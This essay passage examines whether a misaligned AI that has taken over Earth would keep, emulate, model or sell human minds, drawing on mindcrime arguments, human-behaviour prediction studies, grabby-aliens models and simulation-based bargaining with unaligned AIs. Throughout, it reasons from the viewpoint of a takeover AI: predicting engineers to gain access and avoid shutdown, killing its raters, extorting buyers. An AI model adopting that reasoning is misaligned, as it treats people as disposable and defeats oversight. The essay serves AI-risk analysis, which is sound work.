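*Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?* also argues that curiosity would not save people even if the AI had it, because on almost any set of values, the most fascinating minds the AI could build would not be human.

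That argument seems right for an AI that wants to know what minds can be like, but it is less convincing for one that wants to know what happened on Earth. No mind the AI designs can tell it how a particular language changed, or what its own makers were thinking when they trained it. The evidence on those questions is unique. But the AI could get most of it by scanning the people who remember what happened, and after that it would have no need to keep them alive.

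### Relics, and what a researcher would keep

An AI might also value human history even if it had no question to answer about it. Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI is very unlikely to keep people alive for that reason. It might keep only their preserved brains, or only a digital file. They allow for some exotic cases in which it occasionally runs emulations in a controlled setting.

An AI that cared about its history would be more likely to record all 8 billion people, and less likely to delete anyone, than one with only a scientific interest in humans. A scientist can study a sample and discard it when the results are in, but an archivist wants the originals, or exact copies of them, to last. The AI's historical interest might fade if it met other civilisations and human history became one of many, though by then the records would already exist and keeping them would take almost no resources.

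Neither motive gives the AI much reason to keep many people living in their own bodies. While its scanning was untested, it could have good reason to hold a few thousand living people for measurement and comparison, and as a backup in case the scans failed. That stage might last for years if the AI wanted to follow children as they grew up, or end within weeks if the emulations proved accurate. Afterwards it would mostly have scans stored as files. It would run an emulation to answer a question that the file alone could not, then stop it.

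## Modelling human minds in order to predict them

An AI could contain human minds, or something close to them, without preserving anyone. To predict people, it could build models of them from what they had written and recorded, and keep running those models after everyone had died. Some of the more detailed models might themselves be people.

### Which predictions an AI would still need

An AI planning a takeover would have strong reasons to predict people well, because one wrong prediction could get it shut down. It would want to know whether its makers would notice what it was doing, how a government would respond, and what would persuade a particular engineer to give it access.

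The AI would have much less need to predict humans after the takeover. If it kept some people alive, its guards would have to anticipate escape attempts, but a crude model of those people would probably be enough, because the guards could watch them and intervene.

An AI might also model its makers to find out where it came from. Yudkowsky's *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI* discusses goals that refer to the causes of an AI's inputs, such as a goal that identifies the programmers as whoever is pressing the keys. An AI with such a goal has to work out what actually caused its inputs before it can tell what the goal requires. It would still face that question after the takeover, but it would need to settle it only once, and training logs might help more than a model of anyone's mind.

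The AI's need to predict people could grow after the takeover if its goal depended on human judgment. In a comment on Yudkowsky's *Mindcrime*, an entry in the online alignment reference work Arbital, Christiano imagines an AI whose goal is whatever an idealised Yudkowsky would think good after a thousand years of reflection. A botched version of that AI could be indifferent to people. For example, training might leave an AI wanting whatever outcome its human raters would have scored highest after reading a summary. It would give the raters' welfare no weight, but even after killing them it would still have to predict them, because its goal depends on what they would have said. If a better prediction improved its use of the 20 billion galaxies within reach by one part in a billion, the prediction would be worth 20 galaxies to it.

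Nobody knows how likely training is to produce a goal like that. An AI that wanted titanium cubes would have no use for its makers' opinions once it was in control.

### Modelling whole civilizations

Even the cube maximiser might expect to meet other evolved species. It would then have reason to estimate how common they are, what sort of AIs they build, and whether those AIs fight or trade.

Yudkowsky gives three reasons why an advanced AI might think about alien civilizations in great detail. It might be trying to explain the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why people see no sign of aliens in a universe with so many planets. It might suspect that it is in a simulation and want to know who would have built one. Or it might follow a decision theory that requires it to consider what copies of itself would do inside other people's simulations. In *AI creation and the cosmic host*, Bostrom writes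 that humanity probably exists within a "cosmic host", some set of civilizations, simulators or superintelligences whose preferences dominate at the largest scale. An AI that agreed would have a broader motive, because it would want to know those preferences.

An AI that wanted to predict alien civilizations and the AIs they build could start from humans and vary the conditions. It might simulate the history of a species with shorter lives or no coal many times and count the outcomes. Most of this wouldn't require modelling individual minds, just as an economist can forecast the demand for bread without modelling each shopper. But an alien AI's goals might depend on what a few of its makers wanted, what they overlooked, and how they argued while training it. That would give the predicting AI a reason to model that small group closely.

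In Arbital's *Modeling distant superintelligences*, Yudkowsky recommends designing the first powerful AIs not to think about aliens at all, mainly because an AI that modelled a hostile superintelligence might fall under its influence. He knows of no task that requires an AI under human control to think about aliens. A commenter doubted the danger, since an AI with that much computing power would presumably also be thinking about how to think. People could impose such a ban only while they still had some control over the AI.

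### Mindcrime

Bostrom uses the term *mindcrime* for moral harm done inside an AI's own computations. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) describes an AI that creates conscious beings within its own mind and perhaps abuses them. A digital mind might create such a being by imagining a character too thoroughly. If it used "method acting" to play someone in pain, Bostrom and Shulman write, the character might suffer while the digital mind felt fine.

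Yudkowsky's *Nonperson Predicates* (2008) sets out the problem by comparing the prediction of people with the prediction of planets. Astronomers found Neptune because Uranus strayed from its expected path, which they had worked out by calculating where a simplified Uranus would be from moment to moment. An AI trying to predict a human as accurately as possible might end up calculating the states of a mind in the same way. Its model would have to predict what the person says when asked whether they are conscious. A sufficiently detailed model would answer yes, for much the same reasons that the person would.

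An AI's model of a human mind could have the wrong memories, or leave out much of what the real person feels, and still be a person of some sort. So an AI could commit mindcrime with models far too inaccurate to count as anyone's survival. Yudkowsky thinks this could happen even while an AI solves mundane problems. To follow the directions on a toaster oven, for example, you have to work out what their author meant.

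There could also be many more models than people. An AI that was unsure what somebody was like might consider a million versions of them, discarding each one that didn't fit the evidence. In Yudkowsky's phrase, these would be people "who die when they are disproven". (How much they might suffer first is a separate matter.)

The main counterargument is that a good predictor wouldn't simulate individual people at all. You can calculate the chance of getting at least 60 heads in 100 coin tosses with a formula, without working through any particular series of tosses. An AI might likewise calculate with a range of possibilities for each feature of a mind, without settling on one exact human. Yudkowsky accepts that advanced AIs might usually work this way, but replies that the calculation could still resemble a person closely enough to be conscious. Labelling part of a model "abstract" doesn't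 remove it from the computation, and the rest of the mind might be modelled in full detail.

The formula for coins works because each toss is independent. People's choices depend on what they and others did before, and 30 yes-or-no choices in a row can go about a billion different ways. When scientists have no formula, they often use sampling. Weather forecasters run their models many times from slightly different starting conditions and count how often it rains. If an AI ran 10,000 versions of a person, the share that made a given choice would usually be within one percentage point of the probability implied by the model. An AI might find a shortcut that today's forecasters lack, but the counterargument holds only if there is a shortcut for every question worth asking, or at least every one that involves a detailed mind.

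### Why a test for persons is hard to find

Yudkowsky's proposed safeguard is a *nonperson predicate*, a test for which programs an AI may safely run. His *Nonperson predicate* defines the test as having two possible answers, "Don't know" and "Definitely not a person". The test may return "Don't know" for any number of harmless programs, but it must never return "Definitely not a person" for a person.

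A test that always returned "Don't know" would meet that definition but be useless. A useful test has to approve programs complex enough to predict humans reasonably well. That doesn't take a full theory of consciousness, but it does require knowing at least one property that every conscious program must have, or one that rules consciousness out.

The test also can't approve broad classes of program in advance. Even a simulation of gravity could contain a person, because, as Arbital's *Mindcrime* points out, a large enough system of orbiting bodies could work as a computer that runs one. The difficulty is worse if the AI is searching for the best predictor the test will allow. Because it is trying to predict a person, the best program that passes may well be a person whom the test fails to recognise. As one commenter noticed, a test that involved running each program and asking it whether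 it was conscious would already have done the harm.

Christiano thought the problem was much easier. He argued that an AI wouldn't need an exact definition if it could roughly predict which computations people would object to, and that it could avoid doubtful cases or ask about them. An AI with even a primitive understanding of Yudkowsky's views could predict that he wouldn't want it to simulate him for a thousand years. Yudkowsky answered that learning to make such judgments well might itself involve simulating trillions of versions of him.

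Christiano's reply seems reasonable for an AI that wants people to approve of everything it does, including how it thinks. But the AI that wants high scores from its dead raters could simulate them as often as it liked and leave that out of the summary, which is all their scores depend on. A strictly indifferent AI would have no reason to apply a nonperson predicate either, unless its makers had built in one that still worked after the takeover.

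### How well people can be predicted without copying a brain

Current AI systems already predict a good deal of human behaviour without copying a brain. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) describes Centaur, a version of Meta's open language model Llama 3.1 70B that was trained further on 10.7 million choices made by 60,092 people in 160 psychological experiments. The training took about five days on a single AI chip and added parameters equal to only 0.15% of the original number.

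They then tested Centaur on people whose choices weren't in its training data. As a geometric average, Centaur gave a probability of about 64% to the choice a person actually made, against 57% for specialised psychological models and 56% for Llama without the extra training. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment. It also beat them when an experiment's story changed from spaceships to magic carpets, and when a two-option gambling task gained a third option.

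Centaur outputs a probability for each option directly, without running many versions of a participant, much as the counterargument about coin tosses would suggest. Once a model of this size has processed the instructions and earlier choices, each further prediction takes around 140 billion operations, thousands of times fewer than the lowest estimate for emulating one second of brain activity.

But predicting someone's next choice is easier than behaving like them. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* with a gambling task in which one of two options pays out more often until the odds swap halfway through. A model that always predicts that a person will repeat their last choice will be right most of the time, and wrong mainly when the person switches. But if the model does the task itself, it will never switch, even after the odds swap.

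When Namazova and colleagues had Centaur play such a game with its own choices fed back to it, it adapted only weakly, and in some runs it kept choosing the old option to the end. It also made far more errors than people do in a card-sorting test that wasn't in its training data. A third task tests whether people explore more when they have more turns left. Binz and colleagues found that Centaur explored about as much as humans and earned similar scores (54.1 against 52.8), but Namazova and colleagues found that it didn't reproduce the effect of having more turns.

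Researchers have also questioned how Centaur gets its results. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) took the four tasks on which it did best and replaced the instructions with a command to always choose the letter J. Centaur still predicted the human choices better than the specialised models did. On two of the tasks, it beat them even when it saw only the list of earlier choices. It did worse than with the proper instructions, so it was using them to some extent, but much of its success evidently came from patterns in the answers. A news story in Science (2025) reported critics' complaints that Centaur could recall far more digits than a person and respond at superhuman speed.

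For psychologists, this is a reason not to treat Centaur as a theory of the mind. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) describes it as a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) notes that, on a task that separates planning from habit, Centaur reproduces the human mixture of the two although it has no explicit mechanism for planning. These criticisms are mildly reassuring for anyone worried about mindcrime, since they suggest that a system can predict people without doing what their minds do. One result is weak evidence against this. After its extra training, Centaur's internal states matched recordings of human brain activity somewhat better than Llama's did, though Binz and colleagues had trained it only on behaviour.

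### Predicting a particular person

Centaur's training data contain very little information about each participant. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) tried to predict particular people. The researchers had an AI interview 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their life stories and their views on society. In the current version of the study, they gave the interviews to Claude Opus 5.5 and asked it to answer survey questions as each person would. They also trained a smaller model on other participants' answers, and asked the participants the same questions again two weeks later.

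| Source of the answer | Match with the person's original answers |
|---|---|
| Most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Claude, given the person's demographics | 60.4% |
| Claude, given the interview | 69.4% |
| Claude, given the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| Smaller model, given the same material and trained on other participants | 75.2% |
| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% |

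An earlier version became known for agents that were 85% accurate. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains that this figure was the agents' match as a share of people's own consistency, not the raw match. By the same measure, Claude with both sources now reaches about 92%. Most of the benefit came from a small amount of text, since the match fell only from 69.4% to 67.1% when Park and colleagues randomly deleted 80% of each interview.

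The models did much worse at predicting what people would do with real money. In five economic games, the interviews and surveys did not improve the predictions, and Claude's were no more accurate than guessing the average choice for everyone. Claude predicted that people would behave more rationally than they did. In five psychology experiments, it ranked the effects by size quite well but typically overestimated them by a factor of about five.

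Predicting groups takes even less information. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes a model that can run on a laptop and uses no interviews. It got the direction of differences between groups right 84.3% of the time, counting a prediction of no difference as half right. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 80.9% but was more accurate than the small model on new questions.

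An imperfect model can also be good enough for research. *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (Jagadish, Strittmatter et al., 2026) describes AI agents that developed theories of how people choose between two products, using experiments on Centaur alone. Over 25 rounds, the agents designed experiments to separate two rival theories and rewrote whichever did worse, so Centaur's predictions only had to be right where the two theories differed. Jagadish and colleagues then compared the final theories with ten experiments on real people. The better theory had an average squared error of 0.021, against 0.110 and 0.161 for the two standard theories the agents started from. Theories developed with human participants scored 0.018, but they had the advantage of being built from the same ten experiments.

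### What a superintelligence might need beyond this

An AI probably wouldn't need detailed models of human minds to answer ordinary questions, such as how voters would react to a power cut or whether an engineer would open an attachment. Something like today's systems with better data would probably do well.

No experimental data come close to answering the harder questions, such as what a person would think after a thousand years of reflection, or how a species with different instincts would train its first AI. Jagadish and colleagues advise switching to human participants when an experiment differs too much from what the simulator has learned. An AI that had killed everyone couldn't do that, so it would have to trust its approximations or run something closer to a real mind.

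The present scores also don't show how much detail the last few percentage points would require. Some of the remaining error comes from people's inconsistency, which no interview could explain but a brain scan might. A superintelligence might find far more efficient ways to predict people than any human researcher has, but it would also have so much computing power that it might not bother. Yudkowsky thinks that, with unlimited computing power, the most accurate way to model humans would almost certainly include simulating many possible versions of them. He doesn't claim to know how close a real superintelligence would come to that limit.

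A model that predicts a person accurately is not necessarily a person itself. A table of everything someone said last year would reproduce their words perfectly, but hardly anyone would think it was conscious. Bostrom and Shulman expect a sufficiently faithful brain emulation to be conscious, and they think that significant consciousness takes significant computation. They add that many current theories, read literally, imply that even very simple systems are slightly conscious, though they suspect that those theories or readings may be wrong. In *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, Ward proposes that a person must have agency, an understanding of other minds and self-awareness, and finds the evidence on whether current AI systems meet these conditions inconclusive. A model built to predict how someone plans, deals with friends and thinks about themselves would be under pressure to imitate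 all three. The simplest predictors are probably not people and a near-emulation probably would be, but nobody yet knows where between them personhood begins.

### How long each model would run

An AI will add detail to a model as long as it values the extra accuracy more than the extra computation. During the takeover, predictions about people are very valuable, but computing power is scarce and the AI needs answers quickly, so it would tend to use quick approximations. Afterwards, it has plenty of computing power and much less need to predict anyone. It would run many detailed models only if some questions about minds were still worth answering after it had won. The most likely such questions are what its raters would have approved and what other civilizations are like.

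Most runs would be short, because the AI needs to simulate only a few seconds of thought to predict one reply in a conversation. *Superintelligence 12* (Grace, 2014), a reading-group post on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, describes an AI that simulates people to learn about psychology and quickly destroys them, as an example of mindcrime. But if the AI ran 10,000 versions of somebody for ten seconds each, it would create about 28 hours of thought to answer one question. A faster computer would finish sooner, but if Bostrom and Shulman are right that subjective time depends on the amount of computation, the simulated minds would experience just as much.

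The thousand-year reflection is the extreme case. Even with today's chips and the highest estimate of what a brain emulation requires, it would use about as much energy as the Sun emits in a minute, so energy would be no obstacle to an AI that had spread through the solar system. To simulate a civilization, the AI could use coarse statistics for centuries and model individual minds only for the months that mattered.

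For all these purposes, the AI would mainly use models of humans built from stored records. It could model most people from text and video, but if its goal depended on its raters' judgment, it would want scans of their brains, and might run full emulations of them when it didn't trust anything simpler. As with experiments, it would need living people only to check its models. After a run, the AI would save the model only if it expected to use it again.

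## Keeping humans to sell to civilizations met in space

An AI might also save human minds that it never expected to use itself if it thought someone else might one day buy them. It wouldn't have to care about people or be curious about them.

In the online resources for If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, Yudkowsky and Soares describe an AI that keeps records of the humans who once lived and sends probes in all directions to harvest every star it can reach. Far out in space, the probes meet aliens defended by their own superintelligence. Some of the aliens buy a copy of the record of Earth and run digital humans from it "for their own alien purposes". The humans in this alien zoo can then debate whether everyone technically died. Yudkowsky and Soares don't consider this a happy ending.

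The aliens' superintelligence could make them about as strong as the misaligned AI, so each side may have to trade for what it wants. MIRI's objection that the stronger party would rather take than trade doesn't apply when neither side is much stronger.

Soares had already agreed, in a reply to Christiano under *But why would the AI kill us?*, that an AI might plausibly save people's brain states and sell them to aliens. However, later in the discussion he listed such a sale among several "galaxy-brained" reasons for an AI to spare people, which he found relatively implausible but didn't confidently reject. He also classed restoration by aliens as an exotic afterlife, something that might happen to people after they had died.

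For a sale to happen, the AI must meet another civilization (with chance *m*), the two must trade instead of fighting or ignoring each other (*t*), and someone must want humans (*d*). If the price is *P*, the AI has reason to keep humans for sale when

*mtdP* > *c*.

### When a meeting might happen

*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, by the economist Robin Hanson and three co-authors (2021), presents the best-known model of how far apart expanding civilizations are. The model starts from a puzzle about when advanced life appears. Suppose evolution has to get through *n* very unlikely "hard steps" to produce a species like ours. The chance that a planet has done this by time *T* then rises as *T*ⁿ, so with six steps, a planet with twice as long has 64 times the chance. Most stars last longer than the Sun, some about two thousand times longer. On these assumptions,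 nearly all advanced life should appear long after today, so humans look surprisingly early.

Their explanation is that there is a deadline. "Grabby" civilizations expand at a steady speed, visibly change the space they control, and stop new civilizations like ours from arising there. Once they have filled the universe, nobody else can appear in empty space as we did. The model has three parameters:

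- *The number of hard steps* comes from the timing of events in Earth's history. They take a power of 6 as a cautious middle estimate and 3 to 12 as plausible.
- *The birth rate* comes from treating today as a typical date for a grabby civilization to begin.
- *The speed of expansion* comes from the empty sky. Slow expanders would be visible from Earth as huge patches, whereas fast ones would arrive soon after their light did. We see none, so they probably expand at more than half the speed of light.

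Hanson and colleagues conclude that grabby civilizations already control 40–50% of the universe, that each will eventually control 100,000 to 30 million galaxies, and that our descendants could meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. With a power of 6 and expansion at half the speed of light, the middle half of their simulated waiting times is 490 million to 2.2 billion years, and 1% are under 19 million years. With a power of 12 and expansion at three quarters of the speed of light, the middle half is 190 to 880 million years.

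Critics have attacked the hard steps in particular. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024) proposes that humans took so long to appear because the Earth's surface took that long to become habitable for complex life, rather than because evolution needed a series of lucky events. A commenter on Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, thought you could argue for anything from no hard steps to dozens. Without the hard steps, humans no longer seem so early, so there is less need for a deadline to explain their timing.

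The AI might still meet expanding civilizations even if they are extraordinarily rare. In *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, Kipping (2026) leaves out the hard steps and considers only how often galaxies launch self-spreading probes and how fast the probes travel. At a tenth of the speed of light, probes would have filled half the universe by now if about one galaxy in a million had ever launched them. At close to the speed of light, one in a billion would be enough. With the density of galaxies he assumes, one launch per million galaxies means the launch sites would be about 1.5 billion light-years apart. The calculation doesn't show that any such civilizations exist, and Kipping declines to extend his model into the far future, when meetings would happen.

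The lack of visible alien civilizations is also open to interpretation. *Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?* (2024) objects that a mostly full universe with an empty region around us conflicts with the usual assumption that the universe is much the same everywhere, though astronomers could test the idea by searching other galaxies. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) notes that one such search found no galaxy obviously dominated by a civilization's waste heat, but that machines could expand while giving off less. Hanson and colleagues accept that if expansion is hard to see, we can't infer its speed from the empty sky.

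The most damaging criticism concerns how to reason from our own existence. Tristan Cook's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model*, published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, rebuilds the model and tests it with two rival rules. One rule favours hypotheses on which more observers like us exist, and it gives less than a 0.1% chance that we are alone in the observable universe. The other treats us as a random sample from the observers who exist. With Cook's middle assumptions, it gives an 85–89% chance that we are alone. Hanson and colleagues had implicitly used the second rule, so this result contradicts theirs. Cook's result would reverse if it were certain that planets around long-lived stars can support advanced life. Philosophers haven't settled which rule is right, so *m* could be close to one or fairly small.

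There is even less evidence about *t*. Hanson and colleagues say only that civilizations might fight or keep peaceful borders when they meet. Cook adds toy models of both. In the trade model, a civilization can find worthwhile deals in 37% of the others' territory with one setting of a free parameter and in 90% with another, and nobody knows the right setting.

An AI would also have to be extremely patient. If it valued each year's results one part in a million less than the previous year's, a sale 500 million years away would now be worth to the AI about 10⁻²¹⁷ of its price.

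### What a small chance of a sale would pay for

An AI that has already scanned people for its own purposes loses almost nothing by keeping the scans. The largest archive estimated earlier, a cube of carbon 200 metres across, has less than 10⁻²⁰ of the Sun's mass. Keeping it would therefore be worthwhile even if the chance of selling it for a star were only one in a billion billion.

Making the file or keeping people alive takes more, because it delays the AI's expansion. By Ord's figures, each day of delay loses about a hundredth of a galaxy. Suppose a buyer would give one galaxy in exchange. (It could do this for the cube maximiser by making a galaxy's worth of titanium cubes in its own territory.) The delays below are assumptions, like those in the earlier examples. Preserving everyone's brains is assumed to take two days, and preserving a million brains a proportionate share of that time.

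| What the AI preserves | Delay | Loss in galaxies | Chance of a one-galaxy sale needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| A million people's brains | 22 seconds | 0.0000025 | 1 in 400,000 |
| Everyone's brains | 2 days | 0.02 | 1 in 50 |
| A few thousand living people | 1 day | 0.01 | 1 in 100 |
| Everyone, alive | 1 month | 0.3 | 3 in 10 |

If the AI thought it had a one in 1,000 chance of finding a buyer, it would preserve the million brains and let everyone die. It could grow new bodies from the brain scans when someone wanted to buy them, so keeping people alive would be worthwhile only if they sold for a galaxy more than the scans. The AI would also have to sustain the population until it found a buyer. Over 500 million years, that would mean about 20 million generations, unless it stopped people from ageing.

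An AI with neighbours would lose less by waiting, because it would get fewer galaxies anyway. Suppose an AI will end up with a million galaxies after expanding for a billion years and meeting neighbours on all sides. If it starts a year late, each border forms closer to home by half the distance its probes cover in a year. Ignoring the expansion of space, it loses about 1.5 billionths of its volume, or 0.0015 galaxies, compared with Ord's figure of roughly three for an AI with no neighbours. A month's delay to shelter everyone would then be worthwhile if it gave the AI a one in 8,000 chance of an extra galaxy.

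But the AI has to decide in the first weeks after the takeover, probably before it knows whether other civilizations exist. If it thinks there is a one in ten chance that it is alone, a month's delay loses it 0.03 galaxies on average, almost all of that from the case where it is alone. Living people therefore have a good chance of surviving only if the AI is nearly certain that other civilizations exist.

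### Who would want these humans

One commenter on Soares's post asked why aliens would be more likely than the AI itself to want a human zoo, and suggested it was because there are more of them. If territories are as large as Hanson and colleagues estimate, the region the AI could have reached if there were no aliens has room for between about 700 and 200,000 civilizations. If one civilization in 1,000 wanted humans, independently of the others, there would be about a 50% chance of finding at least one buyer among 700 civilizations, but only a 1.5% chance among 15 immediate neighbours.

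If building an indifferent AI is an easy mistake to make, many of the civilizations an AI meets in space may also be indifferent AIs, with as little interest in humans as the seller. If an AI that wants only cubes met another like it, or one that wants only spheres, neither would bid for the record of Earth unless it expected to resell it.

A reader of the Redwood Research notes objected that kindness in the aliens wouldn't be enough. They would have to be sad that humans in particular didn't exist, and no number of other happy beings could make up for it. A buyer who only wants more happiness can create a trillion contented minds of its own design with the resources it would have traded for human ones. The reader estimated a 5–10% chance that trade with aliens, including trade without any contact, would lead an AI to keep people.

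This seems to be the best objection to a rescue. Greenblatt partly anticipates it in his notes. He accepts that nearly everyone with power may have better things to buy, but a tiny fraction of them spending a noticeable share of their wealth could be enough. Many humans do value existing people over possible replacements, and evolved aliens might as well. It is hard to say whether they still would after a few million years of reflection. A commenter on Soares's post thought that trade might well save people, but said one reason it might not is that aliens could decide that people already alive deserve no special treatment.

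This objection doesn't apply to buyers with no interest in human welfare. A scientist who wants to know how minds evolve can't use an invented species. A collector may want a real species, or may be content with any striking exhibit.

A neighbour might also want the record to understand the AI it was dealing with. Cook suggests that expanding civilizations will simulate younger ones to learn what the civilizations they meet are likely to value. A record of the AI's actual makers would be better evidence than a simulation of typical ones. Such a buyer might pay well, but the AI might refuse to sell, since a rival could use the record to learn how the AI thinks and where its weaknesses are.

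Competition would also hold the price down. A file is easy to copy, so the first buyer could resell it to everyone else for less. The AI may get a good price only from the first buyer.

### Proving that the record is true

A buyer who wants the real humanity has to worry about forgery. By the time of the sale, the AI could make up a planet. At the highest estimate of what brain emulation requires, simulating 8 billion people for a century would take about 1,400 years of the Sun's output, which is nothing beside a galaxy. The memories in such a file would agree with one another, because the simulated people would have lived through the same events. So consistency isn't proof. (A forgery this thorough would itself contain people, who would have had lives, though not on Earth.)

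An AI that can invent a person's memories can presumably also grow a body to hold them, so a living human is no better proof of authenticity than a file. If buyers understand this, they lose one obvious reason to pay extra for living people.

The buyer could look for evidence that the AI can't alter, such as light that left the Earth before the takeover and is travelling ahead of the probes. From hundreds of millions of light-years away, the buyer might use this light to confirm that the planet had oxygen and perhaps industry, but not to check details of any person's life, such as their childhood.

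A better method would be to prove the file's age. Soon after the takeover, the AI could broadcast a fingerprint of the file, a short number calculated from the contents that changes if anyone alters them. A civilization that recorded the signal could later check the file against the fingerprint and know that the AI hadn't invented the contents after the broadcast. The AI might still have faked the file before then, but it had far less computing power at that point, so fabricating 8 billion consistent lives would have been much harder. This works only if the signal is strong enough to detect and somebody records it. Otherwise the buyer must find a way to verify the AI's honesty, or pay less to allow for the risk of fraud.

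Whether the humans are real matters more to some buyers than to others. A fake would be useless to a rescuer who wants to save particular people and would give a scientist wrong answers, but visitors to a zoo might never notice the difference.

### What the buyers would do with them

How the humans would live would depend largely on who bought them. A rescuer might give them a pleasant world and let them run it. A scientist might restart the same person a million times under different conditions. An exhibitor would keep them in whatever condition its visitors preferred, perhaps after editing their minds.

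An indifferent AI would have no reason of its own to prefer a buyer who wants to rescue the humans over one who wants to study or display them. It would insist on good treatment only if someone paid it to, because conditions would put off other buyers. It could sell copies of the same mind to all three, so that one copy of a person is cared for while others are experimented on or exhibited. To prevent that, the rescuer would have to buy every copy, outbid everyone else for exclusive rights, and trust the AI not to have kept a spare. Because the rescuer cares about the humans, the AI could also extort it by threatening to harm them.

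The AI might also wait half a billion years for a customer and, if none came, never run anyone in the file at all.

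## Sparing humans for payment from simulators or unseen civilizations

An AI could sell human minds in space only if it met a buyer, which might take hundreds of millions of years or never happen. But it might also spare people because it suspected that it was in a simulation and that whoever ran the simulation would reward it for sparing them. If the AI was unsure whether it was in a simulation, this could protect real people even if it wasn't.

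David Matolcsi's *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024) traces the idea to a 2007 message by Rolf Nelson on SL4, an online message board. As Turchin's *Message to Any Future AI* describes it, a future friendly AI tests all possible young rogue AIs in simulations. A real rogue AI that knew of the plan would have to wonder whether it was being tested. Nelson's blog post *Things that could go wrong* (2007) presents the idea as only a possible last line of defence. The plan could fail, for example, if an AI destroyed the world before considering whether the world was simulated. Nelson later added that even then, the AI might change its mind and recreate a world for people to live in.

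Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* gave this kind of influence the name *anthropic capture*. An AI is captured in this sense if its belief that it may be in a simulation leads it to act as it thinks the simulators want. ("Anthropic" here refers to reasoning about one's own place in the world, not to the AI company.)

### Ten planets for one

Nelson wanted to deter AIs from harming people, whereas Matolcsi wants to pay them for not doing it. His proposal has four steps:

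1. A civilization like ours succeeds in building an AI that shares its goals, and spreads through a large part of the universe.
2. It runs many simulations of societies that are about to build powerful AI. These have to deceive a young AI that is just smart enough to take over a planet. If computer simulations aren't convincing enough, the civilization can use physical planets under a fake sky.
3. When a misaligned AI takes over a simulated world, the simulators watch what it does. To pass, it must prevent anyone from building another dangerous AI, and change its own code so that it will never harm the humans and will let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. It must do this before it becomes much smarter or starts testing whether its world is real.
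4. If the AI passes, the simulators give it ten planets in the real universe. If it fails, they stop it, and the best it can hope for is a server to run on.

An AI that has really taken over the Earth can't tell whether it is in one of these tests, so it has a reason to behave as if it were. Once it has changed its code, it can colonise the rest of the universe. As it expands, it will grow more confident that it isn't in a simulation, since nobody would bother to simulate so much empty space for it, but by then it can no longer harm the people on Earth.

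Let *p* be the AI's probability that it is in one of these simulations, and suppose that it values planets linearly, so that ten are worth ten times as much to it as one. If it spares people, it gains ten planets with probability *p* and loses one with probability 1 − *p*. Sparing them pays when

10*p* > 1 − *p*,

which means when *p* is above 1/11, or about 9%. More generally, if the AI would lose *C* in the real world and the simulators pay *P*, then *p* must be above *C*/(*C* + *P*).

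| Loss if the world is real | Payment if it is simulated | *p* must be above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 planet | 2 planets | 33% |
| 1 planet | 10 planets | 9% |
| 1 planet | 100 planets | 1% |
| 0.3 galaxies (a month's delay) | 10 planets | 99.9999999% |
| 0.3 galaxies | 3 galaxies | 9% |

The fourth row, which assumes 100 billion planets per galaxy, shows that ten planets would be far too little if sparing people delayed the AI's expansion by a month. Matolcsi recognises this, and says the payers should find out how much the AI would lose from a delay and offer well above that. Allowing for the possibility of alien neighbours, he estimates that it would lose at most one part in 100 million of what it could reach from a year's delay. He thinks enough people would be willing to offer one part in 10 million, which restores the ratio of ten to one. Even small groups of people could own shares of this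 size. If everyone now alive got an equal share of the universe, 80 people would together own one part in 100 million.

### An AI that only wants to survive

The threshold is much lower for an AI that cares only about its own survival, because extra planets are of little use to it. Matolcsi suggests offering it a lottery instead of planets, in which the simulators would let it live with 50% probability if it spared people and at most 25% if it harmed them needlessly. If sparing people in the real world lowered its chance of survival by *d*, it would spare them when 0.25*p* > (1 − *p*)*d*. If *d* were one billionth, which is more than Christiano's estimate of the risk from surviving humans, *p* would only have to be above four billionths.

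Matolcsi also hoped that simulators could get this AI to do more than spare humans. They would guarantee its survival if it built a successor that shared human goals, gave the successor power, and kept only some protection for itself. But giving up power is much riskier for the AI than leaving a planet alone. If doing so lowered its real chance of survival by ten percentage points, compared with sparing people, *p* would have to be above one in six. The AI might also prefer to keep the universe, simulate its own youth many times and let all its copies live. Commenters added that anyone else with enough computing power could offer the AI survival in return for something else. Matolcsi later agreed that this larger bargain would probably fail.

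### Trading without simulations

The AI's estimate of *p* depends on how many civilizations succeed and how many simulations they run. In an example from the comments, half of all civilizations succeed and each successful one simulates two takeovers, so there are two simulated takeovers for every real one. An AI that knew nothing else should think it has a two in three chance of being in a simulation.

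If a share *s* of civilizations succeed and each runs *n* simulations, there are *sn* simulated takeovers for every 1 − *s* real ones. Putting those odds into the AI's decision gives

*s* × *nP* > (1 − *s*) × *C*.

The number of simulations matters only through its effect on *nP*, the total that each successful civilization hands over. A million simulations at ten planets each have the same effect as one at 10 million planets. Soares wrote in the comments that neither the simulations nor their number contributed to the argument. An AI that wants titanium cubes to exist will consider how many more there will be if AIs like it spare people, not how many copies of itself are in tests.

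Without the simulations, the proposal becomes an *acausal trade*, in which two parties who can never communicate each act on a prediction of what the other would do. A civilization that survived wants misaligned AIs elsewhere to spare the people in their power, and those AIs want cubes. If the survivors can predict which AIs would spare people in return for cubes, they build cubes for those AIs. An AI that can predict this spares the people in its power. Each side gives up something it values less than what it gets, as in ordinary trade.

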